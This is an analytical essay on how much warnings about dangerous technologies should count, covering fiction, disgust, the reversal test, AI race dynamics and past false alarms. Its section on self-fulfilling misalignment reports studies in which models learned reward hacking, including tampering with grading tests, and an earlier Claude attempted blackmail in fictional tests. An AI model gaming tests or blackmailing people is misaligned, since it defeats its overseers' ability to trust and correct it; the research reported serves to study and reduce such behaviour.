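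In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky complained that when he tried to introduce the subject of advanced AI, more than half of the people he spoke to immediately mentioned *Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Isaac Asimov's robots. They didn't believe the films were true, but they treated them as history from another planet, as if a machine had already started a nuclear war on Alpha Centauri and the only question was whether it would happen again here.

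Yudkowsky's deeper objection is that authors can't say "I don't know". A forecaster can put 30 per cent on one outcome and 20 per cent on another, but a novelist has to choose one and fill in the details, down to the colour of a character's earrings. To show how badly forecasting and storytelling mix, he writes a parody in which a hero boards an alien spacecraft with a titanium sword (30 per cent), a crowbar (20 per cent) or a black discus from the ruins of Stonehenge (45 per cent).

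Every detail added to a story makes it more vivid but less likely to come true. Someone who starts by asking whether AIs will put people in capsules, as in *The Matrix*, has already picked one specific future out of an enormous number of possible ones. Yudkowsky thinks most of the work in forecasting is finding the possibilities that deserve attention, and people who borrow one from a film skip that work.

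Fiction can also make dangers look smaller than they are. Yudkowsky quotes Bostrom's remark that nobody makes films in which humanity suddenly goes extinct without warning, although this may be much more probable than a war in which human heroes, included because audiences like them, beat the robots. Yudkowsky is now a leading advocate of stopping the development of superintelligence, and he clearly doesn't think that discarding the films weakens his case. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, has a similar complaint. Emilia Javorsky, who directs its Futures programme, says in Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI* that at first "every article that came out about our work had a Terminator in it".

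In a clear case of overuse, opponents of vaccination cited the film *I Am Legend*, in which a disease wipes out most of humanity. According to *Appeal to fiction*, a wiki entry on this kind of argument, the screenwriter Akiva Goldsman responded: "It's a movie. I made it up." The opponents also got the plot wrong, because the disease in the film comes from a genetically engineered measles virus, not a vaccine.

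### How far a warning should move an estimate

Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, shows how weak an indiscriminate warning is. The figures here are invented. Suppose that 10 per cent of new technologies are seriously harmful, and that storytellers condemn 90 per cent of the harmful ones and 70 per cent of the harmless ones. Out of 1,000 technologies, they condemn 90 of the 100 harmful ones and 630 of the 900 harmless ones. Only 90 of the 720 they condemn are harmful, which is 12.5 per cent:

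P(harmful | condemned) = (0.9 × 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.9) = 0.125

A warning from storytellers should therefore raise the estimated chance that a technology is harmful only from 10 to 12.5 per cent, even though they condemn nearly all the harmful ones. The absence of a warning would be more informative. Storytellers do not condemn 10 of the harmful technologies and 270 of the harmless ones, so a technology they never condemn has less than a 4 per cent chance of being harmful.

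Repeated warnings add evidence only if they are independent. Ten independent condemnations would raise the estimate to about 58 per cent. But writers borrow from each other, and ten stories about robot uprisings by writers who grew up on the same films may provide little more evidence than one.

The estimate depends mostly on how often the warner condemns something harmless:

| Warner | Condemns, of harmful technologies | Condemns, of harmless technologies | Chance of harm after a warning |
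|---|---|---|---|
| Storytellers | 90% | 70% | 12.5% |
| A more selective warner | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| A very selective warner who misses half the dangers | 50% | 2% | 74% |

So someone who misses half of all dangers can be far more worth listening to than someone who misses hardly any. An engineer who has approved dozens of designs and objects to one belongs in the last row, while a columnist who objects to everything belongs in the first, whether or not the objections draw on fiction.

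A 12.5 per cent chance of harm may still be reason enough to stop if the loss would be a hundred times the benefit. But with a loss that large, the 10 per cent chance estimated before considering the story was already reason enough. The estimated size of the loss justifies stopping, and the story adds almost nothing to the case.

### Whether films change minds

There is little evidence that fiction is the source of many people's fears, as one might expect if critics were overusing it. The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested fiction's influence in a survey experiment on autonomous weapons, which they published in 2018 and described for Good Authority, a political science website. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which popular science-fiction films and series they had seen, including several with killer robots, and what they thought of weapons that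 can select and attack targets without a human decision. Half answered the questions about films first, so that science fiction would be on their minds, and half answered them afterwards. Young and Carpenter also tested whether calling the weapons "killer robots" made a difference.

Neither the label nor the order of the questions had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. People who had seen many science-fiction films were more opposed to the weapons, especially if they had answered the film questions first. Young and Carpenter conclude that most opposition comes from legitimate fears about the weapons. Their respondents mentioned moral and tactical worries, and few mentioned films. In an earlier survey by Carpenter, the name "Campaign to Stop Killer Robots" also made no difference to how many people supported a campaign for a ban.

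The result for fans is harder to interpret because Young and Carpenter could randomise the order of the questions, but not how many films people had watched. The films may have made fans wary, or people who were already wary may enjoy that sort of film.

Research on attitudes toward AI doesn't show that science fiction generally turns people against it. *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed a nationally representative panel of Americans more than once to see whose views changed. People who followed technology news changed their support for AI, but science-fiction viewing was related to change only in combination with other factors, such as news use. The paper also describes a 2021 experiment that paired pictures of AI with short news-style descriptions. Support was lowest when people saw menacing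 pictures, such as Skynet from *Terminator*, with a description of AI as a danger out of control. It was highest when they saw friendly robots with a description of AI as progress. So a picture from a film may strengthen a claim that it matches.

Science-fiction viewers can also be more supportive of a new technology than other people. *Artists or art thieves?* (Brewer, Cuddy and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 1,035 Americans, found that watching science fiction predicted support for AI image generators. If heavy viewers dislike autonomous weapons but like image generators, they are presumably responding to the technologies themselves. *The Social Impact of AI and Robot Representations in Science Fiction*, a Hungarian review of research published up to 2025, likewise concludes that the effect is complex and depends strongly on context.

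The most recent evidence suggests that fiction may even discredit warnings. For *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 university students in Budapest, none of them studying science or technology. Half of the interviews took place in 2021–22, before ChatGPT appeared, and half in 2024–25. Fifty students brought up science fiction without prompting, and some described *Terminator* without having seen it. The students generally found bad futures easier to describe than good ones, which tended to involve smart homes and robots that do the washing-up, though some imagined a good future in detail. Yet most considered science fiction films greatly exaggerated and thought anything like them was 100 or 200 years away. One student said that films need "some kind of sensation or conflict or struggle", and Yudkowsky makes much the same point.

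Vicsek and Pinter note that people may dismiss a real concern about AI because it sounds like the plot of a film. Their sample was small and unrepresentative, and they didn't test this directly, but the idea fits the Future of Life Institute's experience. Fiction could be one reason people ignore real warnings as well as raise false ones.

None of this rules out an effect on the few people who make decisions. Reynolds (2023), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, cites research suggesting that popular culture shaped how Cold War policymakers thought about security. Fred Kaplan gives an example in *Dark Territory* (2016). In June 1983 Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames*, in which a teenager hacks into a military computer and almost starts a nuclear war, and asked his top general whether this could really happen. A week later the general reported that the problem was much worse than the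 president thought. The next year Reagan signed a directive on computer security. He used the film sensibly, as a reason to ask a question that someone else could answer with evidence.

### Disgust as a guide

People may also cite fiction to express an objection they already have. Policy Forum reports that citizens who mention *Frankenstein* or *Brave New World* in debates about cloning are often describing concerns that come from science's real failures. In the 1990s debates on embryo research, scientists and their political allies brought up those books most often, to reassure people about what they were not doing.

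Such warnings are sometimes based only on disgust. In "The Wisdom of Repugnance", a June 1997 essay in The New Republic, the American physician and bioethicist Leon Kass argued that people should take this feeling seriously. Scottish scientists had announced a few months earlier that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult cell, and Kass wanted governments to ban human cloning.

Kass grants that revulsion is not an argument and that people now calmly accept some things that once revolted them. But he says that in crucial cases "repugnance is the emotional expression of deep wisdom" that reason can't fully express. His examples include father-daughter incest, even with consent, and eating human flesh. Kass thinks that someone who needed a complete theory of what is wrong with these acts before condemning them would have missed something. He therefore puts the burden of argument on those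 who would dismiss a widespread repugnance as timidity or superstition.

Kass also gives reasons for the disgust. He argues that any attempt to clone a person would be an unethical experiment on the resulting child, who would grow up in the shadow of someone who had already lived with the same genes. He adds that parents who chose those genes in advance would be manufacturing a child instead of having one. On this reading, disgust prompts people to look for reasons.

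Disgust is an unreliable warning because it is so easily triggered. The psychologist Paul Rozin and his colleagues showed in the 1980s that people were reluctant to drink juice after an experimenter had dipped a sterilised cockroach in it, although they knew it was harmless. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum argues in *Hiding from Humanity* (2004) that disgust is mainly about contamination, whereas law should be about harm, and that dominant groups have repeatedly directed disgust at Jews, women, gay men and people of lower caste. In 1958 only 4 per cent of Americans told Gallup that they approved of marriage between Black and white people. Many of the others would have described their feelings much as Kass describes his.

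Kass could reply that a prejudice of one time and place isn't the wisdom of humankind, but people can't tell from a feeling of repugnance which of the two it reflects. They have to look at the reasons, and once they have good reasons they no longer need the feeling as evidence. Kass's examples are persuasive partly because the reasons are easy to find. For instance, a father's power over his daughter makes her consent doubtful. New technologies are less familiar, and Kass had earlier objected to in vitro fertilisation, which most people now accept.

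Kass's best argument against cloning in 1997 was also the one that depended least on disgust. The team that made Dolly started with 277 reconstructed eggs and got one live lamb, so anyone who tried the same with people could expect many failed pregnancies and perhaps badly damaged children. This clear harm would justify a ban for as long as the technique remained dangerous. His case for a permanent ban depends on his claims about identity and manufacture, which are much easier to dispute.

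### The reversal test

Some resistance to new technology may be no more than what psychologists call status quo bias, a preference for whatever people already have. In an experiment, the economist Jack Knetsch gave some students a mug and others a bar of chocolate, then offered to let them swap. About nine in ten in each group kept what they had been given, although the two groups should have had much the same tastes.

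*The Reversal Test* (2006), by Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord, proposes a way to detect this bias. People who think that increasing something would be bad should ask whether decreasing it would also be bad. If they think it would, they are claiming that its present level is about the best available, and they need to explain why. If they can't, there is reason to suspect that they prefer the present level only because it is the present one. Bostrom and Ord were mainly interested in technologies that would make people more intelligent. Many who oppose these technologies would also object to making people less intelligent, but it would be a remarkable coincidence if human intelligence were already at its ideal level.

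Life extension, which is on Stross's list, is a good example. Suppose a critic says that a drug giving people another 20 healthy years would be a disaster because the world would become crowded and old people would never give up their jobs. Under the test, the critic should also consider a change that took 20 years away. Almost nobody would welcome that, even though it would make the world less crowded and open up jobs. The critic must then explain why today's lifespan is about right. Saying that longer lives strain society isn't enough, because average life expectancy worldwide has more than doubled since 1900 and few people want to go back.

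The critic might answer that the first 70 years matter much more than the next 20, or that the change would come too quickly for pension systems to adapt. Bostrom and Ord allow for transition problems like these, and a second version of their test removes some of them. In this version, a new disease is about to shorten everyone's life by 20 years, and doctors use the drug to cancel the effect exactly. Years later the disease dies out. If people then stop taking the drug, they will live as long as they do now, and if they continue, they will live 20 years longer. Anyone who would continue, even though stopping would be just as easy, apparently wasn't objecting to longer lives themselves.

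The reversal test only shifts the burden of explanation, in the opposite direction from Kass. It also works only for quantities that can go down as well as up, and the number of self-replicating machines in the wild is already zero. Preferring the present doesn't look like bias when the present is survivable and the change might not be. Bostrom presumably sees no conflict between the test and his urn of inventions, since a critic can pass the test by describing how the change would lead to disaster.

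### Mechanisms and averages

Defenders of the Torment Nexus argument can accept most of this and still say that their warnings don't rest on stories or feelings. Leo Szilard, for example, had both a story and a physical mechanism. In 1932 he read H. G. Wells's 1914 novel *The World Set Free*, in which countries destroy each other's cities with "atomic bombs". Wells got the physics badly wrong, and his bombs go on exploding for days. A year later Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. He later said he wanted to keep his patent on it secret because he had read Wells and knew what a chain reaction would mean. The novel made him think about cities, but he believed in the danger because one neutron might release two. Showing that Wells was a poor forecaster would not have weakened that reason.

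Someone who wants to dismiss such a warning has to say which step in the predicted path to harm would fail. Pointing out that the warning resembles a film isn't enough, because a writer who invents enough disasters will occasionally describe a real one.

The other reply concerns Smith's claim that technology has mostly been good. The average outcome of past inventions is a sensible starting point for judging the next phone or drug. It is much less useful for judging one that could kill everyone, because people who look back on their history will always find that no technology has wiped them out, whether their world was safe or they were lucky.

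Even if one ignores this problem, the record supports less confidence than it seems to. A rule of thumb from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace puts the chance that the next trial fails, after n safe ones, at about 1 in n + 2. After 1,000 inventions without a catastrophe, that gives roughly 0.1 per cent for the next one. Most technologies would be worth that risk if the worst outcome were a recall or a lawsuit, but hardly any would be if it were the end of humanity. The rule also assumes that the next invention is just like the others, which the critic denies.

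But the critic has to support that denial. Critics also told past inventors that their technologies were exceptions. If the size of an imagined disaster were enough to set the record aside, people could protect any warning from the record by imagining a bigger disaster. The critic could justify treating a technology differently by giving some evidence that it has a specific property earlier ones lacked, such as the ability to copy itself outside anyone's control.

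## The case that refusing to build changes little

People can accept that a technology is dangerous and still decide to build it. In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI and thought "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he added, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Altman and Musk helped found OpenAI that December. The email became public years later in Musk's lawsuit against the company.

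Altman's reasoning is an objection to premise 4, that refraining would prevent or reduce the harm. He predicts that someone will build any technology that is possible and useful, and he recommends that careful people therefore build it first. The recommendation could be wrong even if the prediction is true.

### Will somebody build it?

The best-known form of the prediction is Bostrom's technological completion conjecture. In *The Future of Humanity* (2009), he proposes that unless scientific and technological work effectively ceases, people will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology". The EA Forum wiki entry *Technological completion conjecture* extends this to every capability that the laws of physics allow, but Bostrom's claim is narrower. It covers general abilities, not particular machines, and it sets no date, so people could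 put off a capability for 300 years without refuting it. It also doesn't specify who will develop a capability first or what precautions they will take, which is what a developer deciding whether to refuse most needs to know.

Bostrom doesn't conclude that restraint is pointless. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he notes that researchers facing a funding cut insist that somebody else will do the work anyway, but almost never use this argument against a funding increase, even though it would also imply that more money can't speed up the field. His preferred policy, differential development, assumes that people can change the order in which technologies arrive.

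The founders of Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate the economy, argue that people can delay technologies but not stop them. They compare humanity to a stream running into a valley, and cite simultaneous inventions as evidence. Charles Hall and Paul Héroult independently discovered the same way of smelting aluminium in 1886, and Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed telephone patents on the same day. These cases show that an invention rarely depends on one inventor. They are much weaker evidence that restraint fails, because nobody was asking these men to stop.

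A very valuable invention can go undeveloped for years. In "Let's think about slowing down AI" (2022), the researcher Katja Grace gives the example of penicillin. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to make a drug from it until 1939, even though bacterial illness was killing about 300,000 Americans a year. Grace concludes that the economic forces behind technology are weaker than people think. Her conclusion is harder to apply to AI, because companies are already spending enormous sums on it.

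### What one refusal changes

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has defended building powerful AI. In "Core Views on AI Safety" (2023), it argued that some dangers may appear only in the most capable models, so safety researchers need such models to study. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic describes its strategy as a "calculated bet" that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, safety-focused developers should be at the frontier. It also grants there that a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would probably proceed with more caution and less commercial pressure. Anthropic therefore defends building as a response to what others are doing rather than as what everyone ought to do.

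Such a bet usually relies on replaceability, the degree to which others would build the same thing about as soon if one developer refused. Suppose, using invented figures, that a careful developer's system has a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster and a careless rival's has a 20 per cent chance. The table gives the chance of at least one disaster.

| | Rival doesn't build | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
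| Careful developer refuses | 0% | 20% |
| Careful developer builds | 10% | 28% |

The last figure is 1 − (0.9 × 0.8). If the careful developer's choice has no effect on the rival, refusing is safer in both columns. So even if the rival is certain to build, that doesn't justify the careful developer's building too, because it would only add a second dangerous system.

Building first can reduce the danger if it keeps the rival out. The risk is then 10 per cent from building, against 20 per cent multiplied by the chance that the rival would have built, so building is safer when that chance is above half. The philosopher Bernard Williams described a similar case in 1973. George, a chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons, can take a job developing them. If he refuses, the job will go to someone who will do the work with more zeal. Williams thought that George might still be right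 to refuse, because a person's own commitments matter as well as the outcome. But George's refusal does hand the work to someone less careful, because there is only one vacancy. In AI, several companies can build at once, and OpenAI and Google continued after Anthropic entered the field.

A careful developer can also try to make its rivals safer. In the example, its entry would break even only if it cut the rival's risk from 20 per cent to about 11. Anthropic hopes to make rivals safer through research that others can copy and standards that others will follow. There is some evidence that others will follow its standards. In September 2023 it published a policy that tied safety measures to what its models could do, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar policies within eight months. But another competitor can also make rivals hurry, which raises their risk, and nobody has measured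 which effect is larger.

If the rival is a few years behind and nothing will stop it, refusing buys only delay. That is valuable if somebody uses the time to make the technology safer. It can be valuable even if nobody does. The earlier formula for waiting treated a loss as equally bad whenever it came, but if the loss is everyone's death, people at least get to live through the years of delay. Let W be the value of an ordinary year and B the yearly benefit that the technology would add. With a probability p of disaster, a year's delay is worth having when

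pW > (1 − p)B

At a 20 per cent risk, delaying is better if the technology would add less than a quarter of the value of an ordinary year. If it would add more, delaying is better only if it also reduces the risk.

Refusal is most likely to prevent the harm altogether when few people could do the work, or when the others who could have the same reasons to refuse. Developers can easily misjudge whether either condition holds. The historian G. Pascal Zachary notes in *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (Technology and Society, 2026) that fear of a German atomic bomb drove the American project to build one, yet Germany never mounted a sustained effort.

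### The unilateralist's curse

Suppose that five laboratories have each worked out how to make a dangerous virus spread through the air, and that publishing the method would be a mistake. They all want what is best, but each has an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly deciding to publish. The chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 per cent. With 20 laboratories it would be 88 per cent. Bostrom and the philosophers Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem in "The Unilateralist's Curse" (2016). When anyone can act alone, the person most optimistic about acting decides for everybody, and that person is more likely than the others to be wrong.

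The likelihood that someone will break ranks is a reason for laboratories to decide together, and doesn't prove that restraint is futile. If the five laboratories voted and kept to the result, they would publish wrongly only if at least three made the same mistake, and the chance of that is below 1 per cent. If one laboratory rules out publishing, the risk falls much less, from 41 to 34 per cent.

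Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend that people in this position defer to the group, by talking or voting if they can, and otherwise by considering what the group would decide. Their advice is awkward for a developer who thinks it is the only one careful enough to go first, because an overconfident developer would think the same.

The arithmetic assumes that companies make mistakes independently, but AI companies hire from the same small pool and read the same research. If they would all make the same mistake, the chance of error is 10 per cent whether they vote or not. The curse is reversed when any one party can block a project, because the most pessimistic party then decides and good projects get blocked. A vote also achieves nothing if the companies that lose it go ahead anyway.

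### Races and inevitability

Whether developers would keep to an agreement depends partly on what they could gain by breaking it. Grace begins with an ordinary arms race between two sides, in which building weapons uses up 1 unit and a side that builds alone takes the other's 10 units. She then adds a chance that both sides lose everything if either builds. The table gives one side's average payoff.

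| Chance of disaster if anyone builds | Both build | Only the rival builds | Only this side builds | Neither builds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −1 | −10 | 9 | 0 |
| 50% | −6 | −10 | −1 | 0 |
| 100% | −11 | −10 | −11 | 0 |

If there is no risk of disaster, building is better whatever the rival does, and if disaster is certain, building is never better. At a 50 per cent risk, each side does best by copying the other, and on these payoffs the same is true for any risk between 45 and 90 per cent. If the disaster meant a loss of 100 units instead of 10, the range would start at about 8 per cent but still end at 90, because a rival that builds exposes both sides to the disaster anyway. Grace's game also assumes that a second builder adds no risk, which makes racing look better than it otherwise would.

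So over a wide range of risks, developers should build only if they expect their rivals to. Telling everyone that AI is inevitable can then help make it so. *Is AI Dominance Inevitable?* (Eisikovits, 2024) points out that AI companies make money when people adopt AI, so they have an interest in its seeming unstoppable. They may be right, but that interest is a good reason to ask for evidence beyond their word. Eisikovits's counterexample to claims of inevitability is smartphones, which Americans treated as a fact of life for about 15 years before school districts began to ban them. The bans are better evidence that people can limit how a technology is used than that they can stop it from being made.

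Critics of technological determinism, the view that technology develops along a course people can't choose, have trouble applying their theories to present choices. Zachary quotes one of them, Langdon Winner, who complained some 25 years ago that his fellow scholars' theories were useful for reconstructing past choices but "distinctly impotent" about present ones. A scholar can show that the car might have developed differently without knowing how to stop a data centre from being built.

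Grace is also tentative, but she thinks that slowing AI is probably a good idea and that it wouldn't require a world treaty, since countries and professions often converge on caution without one. Others object that a slowdown would mainly restrain developers who care about safety, and that chips and algorithms would keep improving in the meantime, so progress could be more abrupt when it resumed. Grace accepts that some arguments for speed are plausible, but she knows of no decisive analysis either way. She suggests that a careful side can sometimes do better by working on safety research than by racing, because its rival can use the results. Losing to a rival with a fairly safe system may be better than winning with an unsafe one.

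### Warnings as inspiration

Some people go further and claim that warnings speed up the technologies they warn about. They often cite the influence of H. G. Wells's novel *The World Set Free* on Leo Szilard, but the novel mainly made Szilard want secrecy, and it did not prompt the work of the Berlin chemists who split the uranium atom in 1938.

A better example is the letter of 2 August 1939 that Szilard mostly wrote and Albert Einstein signed. It told President Roosevelt that uranium might lead to "extremely powerful bombs of a new type", warned that an enemy might build one, and urged him to support research. Technology and Society traces the Manhattan Project back to this letter, which Einstein later regretted signing. But its first result was a committee with about $6,000 to spend, and a British report in 1941 did more to convince Washington that a bomb was practical. The letter's influence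 is well documented, but how much time it saved is not. Its advice was also very different from telling everyone not to build the bomb.

The modern example is Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which warned that AI could cause human extinction and unexpectedly became a best-seller, as The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* recounts. Musk recommended it in August 2014 and Altman in February 2015, three months before his email. In 2023 Altman wrote that Yudkowsky, who had been warning about AI for longer, was critical in the decision to start OpenAI and had helped the AI company DeepMind get funding. These statements from the builders themselves are much better evidence than a product's resemblance to a fictional plot.

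This evidence still doesn't show that AI would have arrived later without the warnings. Google agreed to buy DeepMind in January 2014, before Bostrom's book came out, and Altman's email gives Google as the reason for acting. Altman also has something to gain from making a leading critic of his company look responsible for it.

The novelist Vajra Chandrasekera and the science-fiction critic Jo Lindsay Walton have suggested that cautionary fiction may make its subject look attractive. This is easy to believe, since a frightening machine is often the most exciting thing in the book. When OpenAI demonstrated a talking assistant in May 2024, Altman posted the word "her", the title of a film about a lonely man who falls in love with his operating system. The film evidently affected how he saw the product, but it is only a guess that it brought the product forward by even a month.

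### When the reader is a machine

A newer form of the worry is that warnings could influence AI models rather than human readers. Companies pretrain language models to predict huge quantities of text, including novels about murderous computers and essays on how AI might deceive people. If a model learns from these how an AI is supposed to behave, the warnings could produce the behaviour they describe. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment, where "misalignment" means behaviour that conflicts with what a model's developers intend.

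Hu, Wright and colleagues reported a preliminary test at Anthropic in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* in January 2025. They trained models on invented documents describing Claude as prone to reward hacking, or getting a high score without doing what the user wanted. The documents discussed cheating but contained no examples of it. In the largest model, the rate of reward hacking rose from 4.7 to 9.1 per cent, while documents in which Claude never cheated lowered it to 3.5 per cent. Realistic further training removed almost all the increase in the worst behaviour, such as tampering with the tests that grade a program, but slight increases in milder cheating remained. A forum post, *consider keeping your threat models private*, cited the experiment as a reason to be careful about publishing descriptions of AI threats.

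A year later, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) published *Alignment Pretraining*, the first controlled study of pretraining itself. They trained four models from scratch, varying only the text about AI. For two of the models, invented documents about AI made up about 1 per cent of the training text. They then gave each model 4,174 scenarios with a choice between an aligned action and a tempting misaligned one. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action straight after pretraining.

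| Training text | Scenarios that the invented documents covered | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misbehaving AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Ordinary writing about AI seems to make models somewhat worse. But the filter removed most discussion of AI, not only the warnings, so the warnings may not account for the whole difference. Adding bad examples slightly affected the model's choices in the scenarios they covered and had no effect in others. After post-training, in which developers teach a model to be helpful and safe, the model with added bad examples behaved better than the ordinary one. The benefit of adding good examples lasted through post-training. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with good examples chose the misaligned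 option 9 per cent of the time, against 34 per cent for the ordinary model. All four models were small, and choosing between two written options is very different from acting in the world.

*How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, which OpenAI published in March 2026, describes a test of the same documents on a larger model, about the size of its o4-mini. OpenAI trained one copy on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AI, another on as many about misbehaving AI, and a third on neither, then taught all three to reason. On the questions that Tice and colleagues had used, the copies ranked in the expected order, but the differences were smaller than in the earlier test. In more realistic conversations, the first two copies behaved as well as the third or better. On tasks where the model could take actions, their average scores didn't differ significantly. OpenAI suggests that either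 kind of document may simply make misalignment more salient to a model.

Two months later, headlines gave a much simpler account. Leistner (2026), in *Anthropic says 'evil AI' stories were responsible for Claude's blackmail attempts*, and Ars Technica (2026), in *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"*, reported Anthropic's explanation of why an earlier Claude had resorted to blackmail in fictional tests. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), the technical post behind the headlines, attributes the blackmail mostly to a gap in safety training. Nearly all of that training was conversation, so when Claude could send emails and use other tools, it fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about how AIs behave. Kutasov and colleagues think it probably learned this from science fiction. Adding documents about Claude's principles and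 stories about admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. This is good evidence that better stories help, but it doesn't show that the old ones caused the problem, since nobody trained a Claude without them.

The effects of good stories may not last either. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 190 million tokens, or word fragments, about an invented charter for assigning crews to trading ships. When the charter conflicted with profit, the model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time. Changing 164 of the 8,192 examples in its later training to favour profit cut this to 13 per cent, although the model still endorsed the charter in conversation. Baines and colleagues mostly ran each condition once, in a simple made-up world, and AI companies may have better methods. Still, if so few later examples can outweigh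 so much earlier training, frightening stories in the pretraining text probably don't determine how a finished model behaves.

That makes the experiments a weak reason to withhold warnings. Developers choose their models' training data, so they can leave out a detailed description of an attack or add stories about AIs that behave well. But engineers and regulators can't act on an unpublished warning.

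## How often past warnings were right

Publishing a warning does little good unless people have some reason to believe it, and the record of earlier warnings is an obvious place to look for that reason. The best-known attempt to assemble this record is the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, published in two volumes in 2001 and 2013. The first volume contained 14 histories of hazards such as asbestos, and in every case people had ignored the warnings.

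A collection like that can't show how often warnings are right, because its editors picked cases in which the warnings were right. The editors saw this problem and invited industry representatives to submit cases of needless precaution, but received no suitable ones. For the second volume, two researchers searched for false alarms themselves.

### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

For *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner searched the literature for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation", and interviewed people in universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They found 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm, most of them from a few books by critics of regulation. They compared each claim with the findings of international scientific panels, or with national reviews and journal articles where no panel had reported.

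A case counted as a "regulatory false positive" if a government had acted against the suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence", defined as 67 per cent or more, that the risk didn't exist. Only four cases met both conditions.

| Hansen and Tickner's verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence is still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones and brain cancer |
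| No government acted | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| The critics looked at only one of several risks | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Removing the risk would create another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

This result is embarrassing for the critics of regulation. They presumably thought they had chosen good examples of needless fear, but the danger was real in almost a third of them. The supposed scares included the destruction of the ozone layer and lung cancer from second-hand smoke.

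It is much weaker evidence that warnings are usually right. The claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism was a false alarm, and Hansen and Tickner cite the large studies that found no link. They leave the claim out of their four false alarms because no government withdrew the vaccine. That makes sense for judging whether regulators overreact, but someone deciding whether to believe a warning should count it.

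The standard of proof also favours those who give warnings. Scientists can often show that something is harmful but can rarely show that it is harmless, so a mistaken warning may remain unsettled for decades. Hansen and Tickner themselves mention that the International Agency for Research on Cancer had placed only one substance in its category "probably not carcinogenic to humans".

Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) first published the classification in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*. The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox objected that same year, in *Regulatory False Positives* (Cox, 2007), that they had called risks real when nobody had demonstrated any harm, for instance by treating regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true values and ambiguous statistical associations as causes. One of the 28 "real" risks is the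 flavouring monosodium glutamate, which the US Food and Drug Administration regards as generally safe. Hansen and Tickner concede that other researchers might classify some cases differently, but they stand by their main finding.

Two of the four false alarms were about diseases rather than technologies. In 1971 American officials had farmers plant extra maize because they expected a crop disease to return and destroy much of the harvest. In 1976, after a new strain of swine flu infected 12 soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey and killed one, President Gerald Ford decided to vaccinate the entire country. The epidemic never came, and about 40 million people had been vaccinated when officials stopped the programme because Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, was more common among those who had received the vaccine. The precaution was itself a hasty use of technology, and one adviser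 had suggested making the vaccine but storing it until the danger was clearer.

The remaining two warnings, about saccharin and food irradiation, came from experiments but were still wrong. Saccharin gave rats bladder cancer, so from 1977 American products containing it had to carry a warning, until scientists concluded that the mechanism in rats didn't apply to people. Irradiation kills bacteria in food, but after animals that ate irradiated food had fewer surviving offspring, American regulators approved no new uses from the late 1960s until the 1980s. The World Health Organization's 1981 review found that food treated at ordinary doses was safe.

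### Leaded petrol

Thomas Midgley, a chemist at General Motors, found that the lead compound tetraethyl lead would stop car engines from knocking. Lead had been a known poison since Roman times, and in 1922, before the compound went on sale, the chemist William Mansfield Clark warned the US Public Health Service that lead dust would collect near the ground on busy streets. When the Surgeon General asked about this, Midgley replied that the company had considered the matter seriously, "although no actual experimental data has been taken". He was still confident that the average street would have no detectable lead.

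*Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* (Needleman and Gee) describes what happened next. In October 1924 five workers at a Standard Oil laboratory in New Jersey died after hallucinations and paranoia, and 35 others there showed severe symptoms. At least six more died at two other plants. Manufacturers temporarily suspended production (Needleman 1997, *Clamped in a Straitjacket*), and the Public Health Service held a one-day conference in May 1925. There, the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson predicted that conditions would "grow worse so gradually" that leaded petrol would be almost everywhere before the public noticed. A government committee then examined 252 drivers and garage workers, found no good grounds for a ban and recommended further study. Sales resumed in 1926, and for several decades the industry or scientists it paid did almost all the research.

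Henderson was right, but he couldn't have proved it. Everyone accepted that large doses of lead were poisonous, but the dispute was about small doses over many years. The first convincing evidence that these lowered children's intelligence came in 1979, according to *Human Health Risks from Low-Level Environmental Exposures*, so people who insisted on proof waited 54 years after the conference. There was little reason to keep lead in petrol during that time, because alcohol also stopped engines from knocking and experts at the time considered it cleaner, though it was likely to be much less profitable.

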